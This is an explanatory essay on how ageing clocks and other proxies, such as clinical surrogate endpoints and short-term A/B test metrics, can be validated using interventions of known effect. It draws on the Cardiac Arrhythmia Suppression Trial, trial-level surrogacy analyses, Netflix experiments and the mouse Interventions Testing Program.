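# Validating biological age predictors and other proxies with interventions of known effect

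## Biological age and the clocks that estimate it

An ageing clock is a statistical model that uses biological measurements, most often from a blood sample, to estimate a person's biological age or how fast that person is ageing. Researchers want these estimates because a trial that tested whether a drug lengthens human life would take decades, while a clock gives an estimate within weeks. But nobody can observe biological age directly, so researchers cannot compare a clock's estimate with the true value. The same problem arises when researchers infer other hidden properties from measurements, such as an AI model's capability. Clocks have to be tested indirectly, and some of the obvious tests are poor.

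A small drug trial illustrates the difficulty. Ten healthy men aged 51 to 65 took growth hormone, the steroid dehydroepiandrosterone and the diabetes drug metformin for a year. Their biological age, as estimated by the GrimAge clock, fell by 2.16 years, according to *Human age reversal* (Johnson, English and colleagues, 2022), a review written partly by staff of the longevity company Tally Health. The trial had no placebo group, so the readings may have drifted regardless of the drugs. Even a placebo group would not have shown whether the drugs affected ageing, because they could have altered only the blood cells whose DNA GrimAge measures. The men's immune systems did change over the year.

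Later trials with placebo groups leave that second possibility open. When 84 adults with HIV-related abdominal fat gain took either semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, or a placebo for 32 weeks, one clock showed an average drop of 3.1 years in the treated group, according to a summary by the health-science site FoundMyFitness. In September 2026 the company Insilico Medicine published an analysis of its own drug rentosertib in 42 patients with a lung-scarring disease, using six clocks that different groups had built from blood proteins, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. Some of the clocks fell by three to four years and one by as much as six, ThePrint reports, with the strongest signals after about four weeks. A drug that relieves a diseased lung might well change the proteins in a patient's blood within a month, whether or not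 it also slows the patient's ageing. The clock readings can show slower ageing only if there is independent reason to trust the clocks.

### Latent properties and proxies

Biological age is a latent property, which means researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from measurements. A proxy is a measured quantity that stands for a latent property or a distant outcome. The output of an ageing clock stands for biological age today, and in a drug trial it often also stands for the illness and death that would take decades to count.

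The concept itself comes from a plain observation, that people born in the same year fall ill and die at very different times. Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues (2025), in *Do we actually need aging clocks?*, define a person's biological age as the chronological age at which the average member of a reference population shows the same pattern of age-dependent features. In symbols,

B = C + Δ

where B is biological age, C is chronological age (the time since birth) and Δ is the gap between them. A 30-year-old whose overall health matches that of an average 40-year-old, the example that Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues give in *ComputAgeBench*, has a Δ of +10 years. A clock supplies an estimate of B, and subtracting C from that estimate gives the person's age acceleration. The term is a little misleading, since a gap in years is not a rate. Sluiskes, Goeman and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the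 biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors*, prefer "ageing divergence" for Δ, on the ground that measurements from a single moment cannot show how fast anyone is ageing.

The meaning of B is less settled than the formula suggests. Kriukov and colleagues say a good measure of it should predict remaining lifespan and the onset of age-related diseases better than chronological age does, separate patients with such diseases from healthy people of the same age, and be expressed in units of time. They also argue that, since biological age exists only as the output of an algorithm, every new clock in effect defines its own. Taken strictly, this would mean that no clock could be wrong, so to ask whether a clock is right, we have to assume that B is something beyond the clock's own output. Sluiskes and colleagues reject the premise that biological age is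 simply whatever a model predicts from traits that change with age, because it would make the percentage of grey hair a valid measure by definition.

### From DNA methylation to an estimate of age

Most clocks use DNA methylation, a chemical modification in which a small group of atoms, called a methyl group, attaches to DNA. Methylation does not change the DNA sequence, but it helps to regulate which genes are active. In mammals it occurs mostly at CpG sites, where the base cytosine is followed by the base guanine. A laboratory chip can measure several hundred thousand of these sites in one sample. For each site, it gives the proportion of the DNA in the sample that is methylated there, from 0 to 1. With age, some sites gain methylation and others lose it.

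To fit a clock, researchers first assemble a table with one row per sample and one column per CpG site. A further column holds the training target, the quantity that the model is to predict. In the simplest and most common design the model is a weighted sum:

estimate = b₀ + b₁·CpG₁ + b₂·CpG₂ + … + bₘ·CpGₘ

The sites far outnumber the people, so a great many different sets of weights would reproduce the target in the training data, and most of them would fail on anyone else. Penalised regression deals with this by charging a price for large weights. The usual version, the elastic net, picks the weights that minimise, up to constant factors,

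Σ(target − estimate)² + λ·[α·Σ|b| + (1 − α)·Σb²]

Here λ sets the total strength of the penalty, and α divides it between two terms. The term that penalizes the absolute values of the weights sets those of uninformative sites to exactly zero, which removes these sites from the model, while the term that penalizes the squares makes the selection more stable, as *Hierarchy and control of ageing-related methylation networks* explains. The researchers then test the fitted model on samples they held out.

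The best-known clock came from this procedure. Horvath (2013), in *DNA methylation age of human tissues and cell types*, pooled nearly 8,000 samples from 51 tissues and cell types and used about half of the data sets to train a model to predict a slightly transformed version of chronological age. The elastic net selected 353 of 21,369 candidate sites, of which 193 gain methylation with age and 160 lose it. In the test data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with chronological age, and half of them were within 3.6 years of it.

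Most of the 353 sites individually correlate only weakly with age, and the clock omits some of the sites that correlate most strongly. Its estimate comes from a weighted sum across the sites, so anything that shifts methylation at enough of them will change the estimate, whether or not it affects ageing.

### Training targets

The regression works the same way for any target, so the choice of target largely determines what a clock can detect. First-generation clocks, such as Horvath's and Hannum's, are fitted to predict chronological age. *Brain age and other bodily ‘ages’* reports that Hannum's clock, from the same year as Horvath's, uses 71 sites, was fitted to 482 blood samples, and correlated with age at 0.91 in 174 others. To use such a clock for biological age, researchers declare the predicted chronological age to be the biological age, a step that the fitting does not justify.

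Levine, Lu and colleagues (2018) argued in *An epigenetic biomarker of aging for lifespan and healthspan* that training on chronological age favours sites that change steadily with time and may discard the sites of interest, which are those that differ between people of the same age. They instead used 42 clinical markers and age to model the risk of death in 9,926 adults from an American health survey with more than two decades of mortality records. Their penalised regression kept age and nine blood measures, including albumin, glucose and C-reactive protein. They converted the result into years and called it phenotypic age. The PhenoAge clock is a second regression, fitted to 456 participants in an Italian study, that predicts phenotypic age from methylation at 513 sites. Among people of the same chronological age, each extra year of PhenoAge was associated with a 4.5% higher risk of death.

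PhenoAge and GrimAge are second-generation clocks, trained to predict mortality or health. To build GrimAge, Lu, Quach and colleagues (2019), in *DNA methylation GrimAge strongly predicts lifespan and healthspan*, first tried to estimate the levels of 88 plasma proteins and a person's smoking history from DNA methylation. Only 12 of the protein estimates correlated above 0.35 with measured levels in people outside the training set. The team then used a penalized regression to predict time to death from those 12, the smoking estimate, age and sex. The regression kept seven of the protein estimates, along with smoking, age and sex, and the methylation estimates use 1,030 CpG sites in total. The team rescaled the resulting risk of death so that its mean and spread match those of chronological age in the training sample.

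Lu and colleagues acknowledge that GrimAge technically estimates mortality risk, and biological age only metaphorically. The 2.16 years in the trial of ten men therefore means that the men's risk of death, as estimated by GrimAge, came to match that of people about two years younger than the clock had put them at the start. The figure is not based on any observation of their later health.

Pace-of-ageing clocks estimate how fast a person is ageing rather than a biological age. Belsky, Caspi and colleagues (2022), in *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging*, used data from a study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. The study measured 19 indicators of the heart, lungs, kidneys, liver, immune system, metabolism and teeth at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45. The team estimated how fast each indicator was deteriorating in each person, added up the 19 rates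 and scaled the total so that the average was one biological year per calendar year. The slowest member of the group aged by 0.40 biological years per calendar year and the fastest by 2.44. They then trained an elastic net to predict this pace from methylation at 173 sites in blood drawn at age 45. Because everyone in the training sample was the same age, the model could not rely on signs of chronological age, or confuse ageing with differences between people born in different decades, which a sample of mixed ages cannot rule out.

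Second-generation clocks generally predict death better than first-generation ones. But a clock that predicts who will die sooner may not capture a treatment's effect. Trials that use surrogate endpoints, which are proxies measured in place of the outcome of interest, have the same problem.

### The biomarker paradox

A first-generation clock that predicted chronological age perfectly would be useless for measuring biological age. Such a clock predicts chronological age C as Ĉ with error ε, so that C = Ĉ + ε. When it is used to measure biological age B, Ĉ serves as the estimate of B. Age acceleration is then Ĉ − C, which equals −ε. This is the training error with its sign reversed, and the clock is fitted to make that error small. If ε reaches zero, the clock gives everyone an age acceleration of zero. Researchers call this the biomarker paradox.

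For example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are all 60 years old, and their true biological ages are 54, 60 and 67. Researchers could not know these true values in a real study. Suppose also that three clocks estimate them.

| | True Δ | Clock P | Clock Q | Clock R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −6 | 60 | 57 | 64 |
| Ben | 0 | 60 | 61 | 59 |
| Cleo | +7 | 60 | 64 | 57 |
| Average error on chronological age (years) | | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

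Clock P predicts chronological age perfectly but gives no information about how well a person is ageing. It returns 60 for both Ada, who is ageing well, and Cleo, who is not, and it would still return 60 for Cleo if a drug lowered her biological age from 67 to 62. Clock Q ranks the three people correctly by biological age and clock R ranks them in reverse, yet both have the same average error on chronological age. Someone who judged the clocks by that error would choose P and could not tell Q from R.

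Sluiskes and colleagues note that, with a large enough sample, methylation data can in principle yield a nearly perfect predictor of chronological age, which would no longer carry a signal about ageing. Such a predictor would still be valuable in forensics, for estimating an unknown person's age from a trace of blood. Correlation with age, which papers often report first, is also a flawed measure of a clock because it depends heavily on the spread of ages in the sample, as Horvath showed. The same clock will look better on people aged 20 to 90 than on people aged 60 to 65.

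Defenders of first-generation clocks can reply that existing clocks are imperfect but that their errors are not pure noise. In the cohorts that Levine and colleagues examined, people whose Horvath or Hannum age exceeded their chronological age died sooner on average. But the association was weaker than for PhenoAge, and when the team put all three clocks into one model, a higher Horvath age was associated with slightly lower mortality.

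Sluiskes and colleagues worked out when such a clock could be expected to carry a signal. Suppose that a marker x depends on biological age:

x = β₀ + β₁·(C + Δ) + noise

In this model the same coefficient, β₁, governs the marker's link with chronological age and its link with Δ. This is the identical-association assumption. If it holds, a marker that changes strongly with age would also separate fast agers from slow ones, so a large weight on it would make sense. The assumption would fail if, for example, hair went grey with age regardless of the condition of the rest of the body, or if a marker differed sharply between healthy and frail people but barely changed with age. If it fails for all markers, the weights in a first-generation clock may capture no more about ageing than random weights would.

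They consider it most realistic that the assumption holds in part. But data that record only markers and chronological age at one moment are not enough to determine how far it holds, because these data do not include Δ. Neither a larger sample of the same kind nor a smaller prediction error helps.

Accuracy on chronological age therefore cannot validate an ageing clock. Researchers can instead test the clock with an intervention of known effect, meaning a treatment whose effect on ageing was established without the clock and whose data were not used to build it. The clock passes if its estimates shift in the direction and by roughly the amount that this effect implies, and fails if they do not change or shift the other way.

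## Why predicting an outcome is not the same as tracking a treatment's effect on it

Clocks trained on mortality avoid the biomarker paradox, because fitting them to death records does not push everyone's age acceleration towards zero. But the records come from observational studies. They can show which methylation patterns are associated with early death, but not whether a drug that changes those patterns also postpones death. Medical researchers faced this problem with surrogate endpoints long before ageing clocks existed, and the methods they developed also apply to clocks.

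### Three causal arrangements

Suppose a blood measurement predicts death well in a group of untreated people. At least three causal arrangements could produce this result, and the prediction could be equally accurate in all of them.

The measured quantity may cause the decline, as high blood pressure does when it damages arteries. A drug that lowers blood pressure should then slow the damage, and the change in blood pressure is some evidence of the benefit. A drug that protects the arteries in some other way would not change blood pressure, even if it saved many lives.

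Alternatively, the decline may cause the measured quantity. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, give the example of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that doctors measure in the blood of men with prostate cancer. High levels are associated with symptoms and death, but the tumour causes the harm. A drug that shrinks the tumour should lower the protein level, perhaps after a delay. But a drug that only stopped cells from releasing the protein would lower it just as well, even as the tumour kept growing.

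A proxy may also predict an outcome because a third factor drives both. In pregnant women with HIV, a low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, is associated with a higher risk of passing the virus to the child. The amount of virus in the mother's blood influences both the count and the risk. Fleming and Powers argue that giving interleukin-2 late in pregnancy to raise the CD4 count would therefore not protect the child. A drug that suppresses the virus could both raise the count and lower the risk.

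An ageing clock that adds up hundreds of CpG sites may well include all three kinds, and its correlation with mortality does not show in what proportions.

### Two treatments that look the same

A simple example shows how far a good predictor can mislead. Let L be a person's ageing, in years, and let S be an influence unrelated to it, such as a recent cold that changed which blood cells ended up in the sample. The proxy is their sum:

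P = L + S

Suppose that L and S vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 years and 1 year respectively. The correlation between P and L is then 3/√10, or about 0.95, which most researchers would consider excellent. Now suppose that a trial tests two treatments.

| | Change in L | Change in S | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Treatment B | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Treatment A makes people two years biologically younger and treatment B has no effect on their ageing, but both lower P by two units. Among untreated people, a one-unit difference in P goes with an average difference of 0.9 in L. Researchers who see only P would therefore credit each treatment with reducing ageing by about 1.8 years, which is nearly right for A but entirely wrong for B.

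The correlation of 0.95 describes how L and S vary among untreated people. It does not limit how far a drug can shift S, and studying more untreated people would not change that. The error can also go the other way, since a drug that lowered L by 2 and raised S by 2 would look useless. The fall in GrimAge in the growth hormone trial could have come from either kind of treatment, or from a mixture of the two.

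### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors often have extra, irregular beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that these arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and eventually more than 200,000 people a year took them there. Nobody had yet tested whether suppressing the beats reduced deaths.

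The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial set out to do so in patients with mild symptoms or none. Twenty-seven clinical centres began randomising patients in June 1987, according to its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature ventricular beats an hour. Before randomisation, doctors tried the drugs openly on every patient to find out who responded. By the end of March 1989, the trial had recruited 2,309 patients, and a drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the double-blind phase, in which they received either the active drug or a placebo.

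This design favored the surrogate, because the drugs had already reduced irregular beats in every patient who entered the comparison. But after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators discontinued both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count of deaths as 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The comparison of moricizine with placebo continued until August 1991, when it also ended because of excess deaths.

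If a damaged heart caused both the irregular beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats would not have saved anyone. But more patients died on the drugs, so the drugs must also have done harm in a way that a count of irregular beats could not detect. Fleming and DeMets consider such unintended mechanisms the most important reason surrogates fail, though they admit that explaining a particular failure is partly speculation, even in hindsight.

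Similar failures occurred elsewhere in cardiology. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, improved the heart's output and patients' tolerance of exercise, but 29% of the patients who took it in a large trial died, compared with 23% on placebo. An analysis of 50 randomised trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments found that they had reduced cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality by 1%. A later trial of simvastatin found a 25% fall in cholesterol and a 30% fall in total mortality. Lower cholesterol was therefore a good guide to simvastatin's effect on total mortality but a poor guide to the effect of the treatments in the earlier trials.

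A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. In a trial that Fleming and Powers describe, interferon-gamma reduced serious recurrent infections by 70% in children with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, but had no detectable effect on how well the children's cells killed bacteria. The investigators had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main measure of success, which would have led them to conclude that the drug had failed.

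### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding when a surrogate can replace the true outcome. Fleming and DeMets reduce them to two requirements. The surrogate must correlate with the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole net effect on that outcome. The second requirement means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve our prediction of the outcome.

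*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the corresponding test. Researchers fit a regression of the outcome D on the proxy P and the treatment Z, where Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others:

D = a + b·P + c·Z

If the proxy captures the whole effect, c should be zero. In the example above, suppose researchers wait long enough for health outcomes to reveal L itself, and use L as D. For treatment B, c is +1.8, because treated patients have aged 1.8 years more than their proxy readings suggest, so the treatment's apparent success was false. For treatment A, c is −0.2, because the proxy accounts for only 1.8 of the 2 years gained.

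The main difficulty is that no trial can show that c, the treatment effect remaining after adjustment for the surrogate, is exactly zero. Every estimate has a margin of error, and in a small trial that margin will include zero for good and bad proxies alike. Failing to find a remaining effect is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Researchers could instead estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate, but Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, say that this has proved statistically challenging. Causal methods can estimate it only by relying on untestable assumptions. In their view, Prentice's criteria remain conceptually important but have not led to convincing claims that any surrogate is valid.

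Hidden common causes of the proxy and the outcome add to the problem. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, but patients are not randomly assigned a value of the proxy, so those with low readings may differ from those with high readings in other ways that affect survival. The regression will attribute some of the resulting difference in survival to the proxy. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that a surrogate can therefore satisfy the criteria without any causal link between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome.

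The test also requires a treatment that changes the outcome. In cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, researchers have proposed the speed at which treatment clears the fungus as a surrogate for survival. *Early Fungicidal Activity as a Candidate Surrogate Endpoint for All-Cause Mortality* found that this speed correlated with mortality. But the published trials provided no evidence that treatment affected mortality, so the last criterion, that the surrogate captures such an effect, could not be tested.

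A treatment can improve a proxy and still worsen the outcome, even when a better proxy value does lead to a better outcome. *Criteria for surrogate end points* calls this the surrogate paradox. For example, a drug might prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 patients through its effect on the proxy but cause 15 through a toxic side effect. The arrhythmia trial would be an example if having fewer irregular beats does in itself improve survival, but the trial could not establish that.

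VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, and later writers on the paradox have considered three dangers, including direct harm. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists his questions for judging a surrogate. Besides asking about direct harm, he asks whether confounding may explain the link between surrogate and outcome, and whether the treatment may change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. For example, a drug could improve a blood marker in 80 patients for whom the marker makes no difference, and worsen it in 20 for whom it does. The average reading would improve, but more patients would die. Answering these questions takes judgement, because data from a single trial are rarely enough to settle them.

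### Comparing effects across many trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians developed an approach that separates two properties of a surrogate and does not require researchers to trace causal paths. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, while trial-level surrogacy means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. Researchers can check individual-level surrogacy in any group of patients, but checking trial-level surrogacy requires a set of randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

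Each trial i contributes one estimate of the treatment's effect on the proxy and one of its effect on the outcome. Researchers then fit a line through these pairs:

effect on outcomeᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁·(effect on proxyᵢ) + errorᵢ

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains. If it were 1, a treatment's effect on the proxy would determine its effect on the outcome, and if it were 0, the effect on the proxy would be no help in predicting the effect on the outcome. To check the prediction, researchers can fit the line to all trials but one, use it to predict the omitted trial's effect on the outcome from its effect on the proxy, and compare the prediction with the observed effect. The novel intervention test for ageing clocks applies the same logic to interventions instead of trials.

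Disease-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer returns or the patient dies, is one of the successful surrogates. Buyse and colleagues count it as a good surrogate for overall survival after surgery for colon cancer, based on a 2005 analysis by Sargent and colleagues of individual data on 20,898 patients in 18 randomised trials. Fleming and Powers also class it as validated, but only for treatments based on the drug fluorouracil. Buyse and colleagues give trial-level figures for several other candidates.

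| Surrogate and outcome | Trials | Patients | Trial-level R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival for overall survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Pathological complete response for event-free survival, operable breast cancer | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Progression-free survival for overall survival, advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
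| The same, later analysis | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

The first result is useful in practice because 20% of these patients relapse or die within about 6 years, while it takes about 13 years for 20% to die. However, the analysis left out one outlying trial. Disease-free survival also has an advantage as a surrogate because it overlaps with overall survival by definition, since a death without relapse counts as an event in both. An ageing clock's reading doesn't include any of the deaths it is meant to predict.

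Pathological complete response means that a pathologist finds no remaining tumour in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. Patients with a complete response had less than half the hazard of relapse or death of those without one (hazard ratio 0.44). Response therefore strongly predicted individual patients' outcomes, but treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably produce better long-term results. Buyse and colleagues suggest that some patients have a better prognosis from the start and do well on both measures, whatever the treatment. Doctors may also give more aggressive therapy to patients without a complete response, which would narrow the gap in survival.

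Critics of the analysis pointed out that it included only 12 trials, compared very different treatments and did not select patients by the molecular type of their tumours. These are good reasons to regard 0.03 as imprecise, but they are not evidence that the surrogate works at trial level, and neither is a strong association among individual patients. The Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response for accelerated approval of a drug but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval.

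The two colorectal results show that a validated proxy can become less reliable when treatments change. Progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies, tracked overall survival closely when doctors had only fluorouracil-based treatments to offer after a relapse. Once they had more effective options, patients could live for a long time after their tumours began to grow, and the relationship weakened. A proxy may also be unreliable for a drug with a new mechanism, because earlier trials give no information about the drug's side effects or the other ways it acts. A clock that passed a trial-level test with several diets might still mislead researchers about a drug that acts on the immune system.

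A single disagreement between surrogate and outcome does not prove that the surrogate is bad. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which a reduction in advanced cancers was a valid surrogate for a reduction in deaths. On average, the trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting one on mortality, because deaths are rarer. Many trials therefore found a significant effect on the surrogate but no significant effect on deaths, although both effects were real. Comparing effect sizes and their margins of error across trials avoids mistaking such a result for a failure of the surrogate.

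### The surrogate index and online experiments

Companies that run websites face a similar choice between fast and trustworthy results. They use A/B tests, in which they show a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. A new feature may attract users for a week but bore them within two months. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the surrogate index in a 2019 working paper to predict such long-term effects from short-term data.

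In this method, researchers train a model to predict the long-term outcome from a set of early measurements, apply it to everyone in a new experiment, and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups. This estimates the long-term effect correctly only if the early measurements together transmit all of the treatment's effect, and if their own effect on the outcome can be identified. This is Prentice's second requirement, applied to a set of proxies instead of one. A larger set may cover more of the routes by which a treatment acts, but no amount of early data guarantees that it covers them all.

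*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked the method at Netflix. The 200 tests compared versions of the company's personalisation algorithms and had 1,098 treatment groups in total. For each group, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict the average outcome over 63 days, then compared the resulting estimate of the treatment effect with the estimate from the full 63 days. They trained the model on data from either the same users before the test or users in a similar test.

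The two estimates led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But a rule that declared every change ineffective would have agreed with the full data about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not statistically significant. The results are more informative for changes with a significant positive effect, which the company would want to launch. Of the changes that looked worth launching after 14 days, 79% still did after 63. But the 14-day data identified only 65% of those that the full data supported. The index never favoured launching a change that the full data showed to be significantly harmful.

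Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week experiments to find as many improvements as with two-month experiments. They judge the shorter tests worthwhile because they could increase Netflix's testing capacity by up to 300%. Missing a third of the improvements is tolerable for a company that can run another test the next week, but it would be less acceptable in a drug trial.

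The Netflix test was also easier than a test of an ageing clock, because the model used early values of the outcome itself. The first 14 days make up two-ninths of the 63-day average it had to predict. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry practitioners, warns that such proxies may do poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-time event, such as a travel booking, or when a company radically changes its product. Death is also a one-time event, and a drug meant to slow ageing would be a radical change compared with the ordinary differences between people that clocks are trained on.

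Netflix has since moved closer to trial-level validation. For a new proxy metric, its researchers fitted models of treatment effects to past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that they compared the new metric with the old one on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests Netflix expected to run. The company has computed the new metric for 257 tests. Ageing researchers have no comparable collection of human trials that measured both a clock and lifespan.

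### Whether moving a clock makes a drug a geroprotector

A geroprotector is a treatment that prevents or delays several age-related diseases at once by slowing ageing. Some researchers have proposed testing candidates in short trials with an ageing clock as the primary endpoint, the measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded. In *Does Modulation of an Epigenetic Clock Define a Geroprotector?*, Schork, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2022) argue that a change in a clock is not enough, because a geroprotector must by definition improve health across several diseases. Atorvastatin lowers cholesterol and lisinopril lowers blood pressure, but these effects don't make either drug a geroprotector, because each drug's intended benefit is confined to one area.

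Four objections have been raised to using biological age clocks as primary endpoints. The clocks correlate only weakly to moderately with one another, so it is unclear whether a geroprotector should move one of them, most or all. They predict illness and death, but not appreciably better than simpler measures such as frailty assessments, and most correlate poorly with standard clinical measures of health. Clock readings are probably consequences rather than causes of age-related processes, so a drug might change the reading without changing the process. Finally, nobody knows how long a change in health takes to appear in a clock, or how long a change in a clock would have to last before health improved.

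Suppose a drug lowers a clock's estimate of biological age but leaves blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and sleep unchanged. The clock may capture only one part of ageing, or the other measures may be poor indicators of long-term health. The clock may also reflect something more fundamental that makes high blood pressure harmless, or the drug may not be a geroprotector. Schork and colleagues doubt that a drug could prevent strokes and heart disease without appreciably affecting blood pressure or cholesterol. They would use accepted health measures as the primary endpoints and clocks as secondary ones.

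This proposal replaces one set of proxies with another, since blood pressure and cholesterol are surrogates too. Several drugs that lowered cholesterol did not lengthen life. Schork and colleagues concede that standard clinical measures are crude. Their case is stronger for a panel of measures than for any single one, because a drug is less likely to improve the heart, kidneys, muscles and immune system together by an irrelevant route than to shift methylation in blood cells that way. But even a panel could miss a rare, fatal side effect that only counting deaths would reveal.

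Some researchers have proposed trials to test ageing clocks. Participants would receive treatments, such as exercise or atorvastatin, that improve particular health measures, and researchers would observe whether the clocks respond. These trials could show how a clock relates to blood pressure or cholesterol. But to show that it tracks ageing, researchers would need a treatment that slows ageing, and nobody has yet proved that any treatment does so in humans.

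## What makes the effect of an intervention known

Researchers can measure a treatment's effect on mouse lifespan before testing how an ageing clock responds to it. Following a group of mice until at least 90% of them have died takes three to four years and costs $100,000 to $300,000, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026). A drug is a fair test of a clock only if its effect is known. The effect counts as known only if researchers have measured it on the outcome itself, established it without using the clock, confirmed it in further experiments, and determined its direction, rough size and scope.

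### Four conditions for a known effect

For a treatment against ageing, the outcome is death or the broad decline that comes before it. If researchers knew only that a drug lowered cholesterol, a fall in the age predicted by a clock would show only that two proxies agreed. Both could still fail to predict survival, as cholesterol did in the early trials of such drugs.

The evidence for an intervention's effect must not depend on the clock that the intervention will be used to validate. If a drug is considered protective because it lowered a clock, citing that fall as evidence for the clock is circular. Choosing which drugs to test by their effect on the clock can introduce the same error less visibly. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate drugs lengthen life, and that a worthless clock falls at random in response to 20 of the 100. A laboratory that tests only those 20 in mice will find, on average,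 two that work. If it then uses those two drugs to validate the clock, the clock will pass both times, because the laboratory tested only drugs that lowered it. The other 18 drugs, which lowered the clock without lengthening life, would expose the error if the laboratory reported them.

Replication matters because many claims of longer life in mice have weak support. Austad and colleagues list common faults, including testing a single inbred strain and using control animals that die unusually young, which makes the treated animals look long-lived. Metformin, nicotinamide riboside and alpha-ketoglutarate all lengthened mouse life in published studies, but a larger programme could not reproduce the results, so a clock that did not respond to any of the three might have been correct.

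The last condition concerns the direction, size and scope of the effect. Without an expected direction, any change in the clock could count as a pass. A rough size helps to separate plausible responses from implausible ones. For example, if a drug lengthens life by 23% because it slows ageing evenly, eight months on the drug should bring about 6.5 months of ageing (8 ÷ 1.23), and an accurate clock should read about a month and a half lower than in untreated animals. A reading ten months lower would suggest that the clock was responding to something else. This calculation assumes even slowing. For the molecular signs of slow ageing that they propose, Austad and colleagues require only that the signs differ between slow-ageing and normal mice, not that the difference grows with the gain in lifespan.

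A known effect is specific to the animals' sex, the dose and the age at which treatment starts. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, lengthens the lives of male mice. In females it has no significant effect when they take it throughout adult life, and it shortens their lives when they start at 16 months. A researcher who recorded only that canagliflozin extends mouse lifespan would wrongly fault a clock for showing no benefit in females.

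### The Interventions Testing Program

The Interventions Testing Program, which failed to reproduce the metformin result, has had support from the US National Institute on Aging for about 20 years. Its design meets most of these conditions. Anyone may suggest a drug in its annual public call. Three laboratories, at the Jackson Laboratory, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio, then each give the drug to male and female mice and record when they die. The mice come from the genetically diverse UM-HET3 stock, so a result is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one strain.

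The groups are large enough that a drug that changes lifespan by 10% has at least an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result, even if one laboratory produces no data that year. The programme publishes all its lifespan results, including those for drugs that had no effect. Since 2015 it has also stored tissue from treated mice killed at 22 months, which other researchers can use to test a clock that had no influence on the lifespan results.

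Median lifespan, the age by which half the animals have died, can reflect diseases of early life that have little to do with ageing. The programme therefore also measures late survival. It pools the treated and control mice, finds the age by which 90% of them have died, and checks whether more treated than control mice are still alive then. This is more reliable than comparing the oldest animal in each group, because the oldest animal's age varies greatly between samples and depends on how many mice the group started with.

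Fourteen drugs or combinations have significantly lengthened life in at least one sex, nine of them only in males. About 15% of the agents that the programme accepts succeed at the first dose tested. Chance could account for some of these successes, because at the usual 5% significance level a useless drug tested in both sexes has roughly a 5% chance of appearing to lengthen life in at least one. Astaxanthin lengthened male lifespan by 12% and meclizine by 8%, but neither did so again when the programme repeated the test in mice from a different year. Agreement between three laboratories in one year is therefore weaker evidence than a second success in a new group of animals. Rapamycin, acarbose, 17α-estradiol and canagliflozin have all had that second success.

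In *Discrimination of normal from slow-aging mice by plasma metabolomic and proteomic features*, Badenoch, Fiehn and colleagues (2025) used these four drugs and calorie restriction to train and test predictors of lifespan. Rapamycin inhibits mTOR, a protein that regulates growth; acarbose slows the digestion of carbohydrates; and 17α-estradiol is a weakly acting relative of the hormone oestradiol. The team took the gains in median lifespan from earlier studies.

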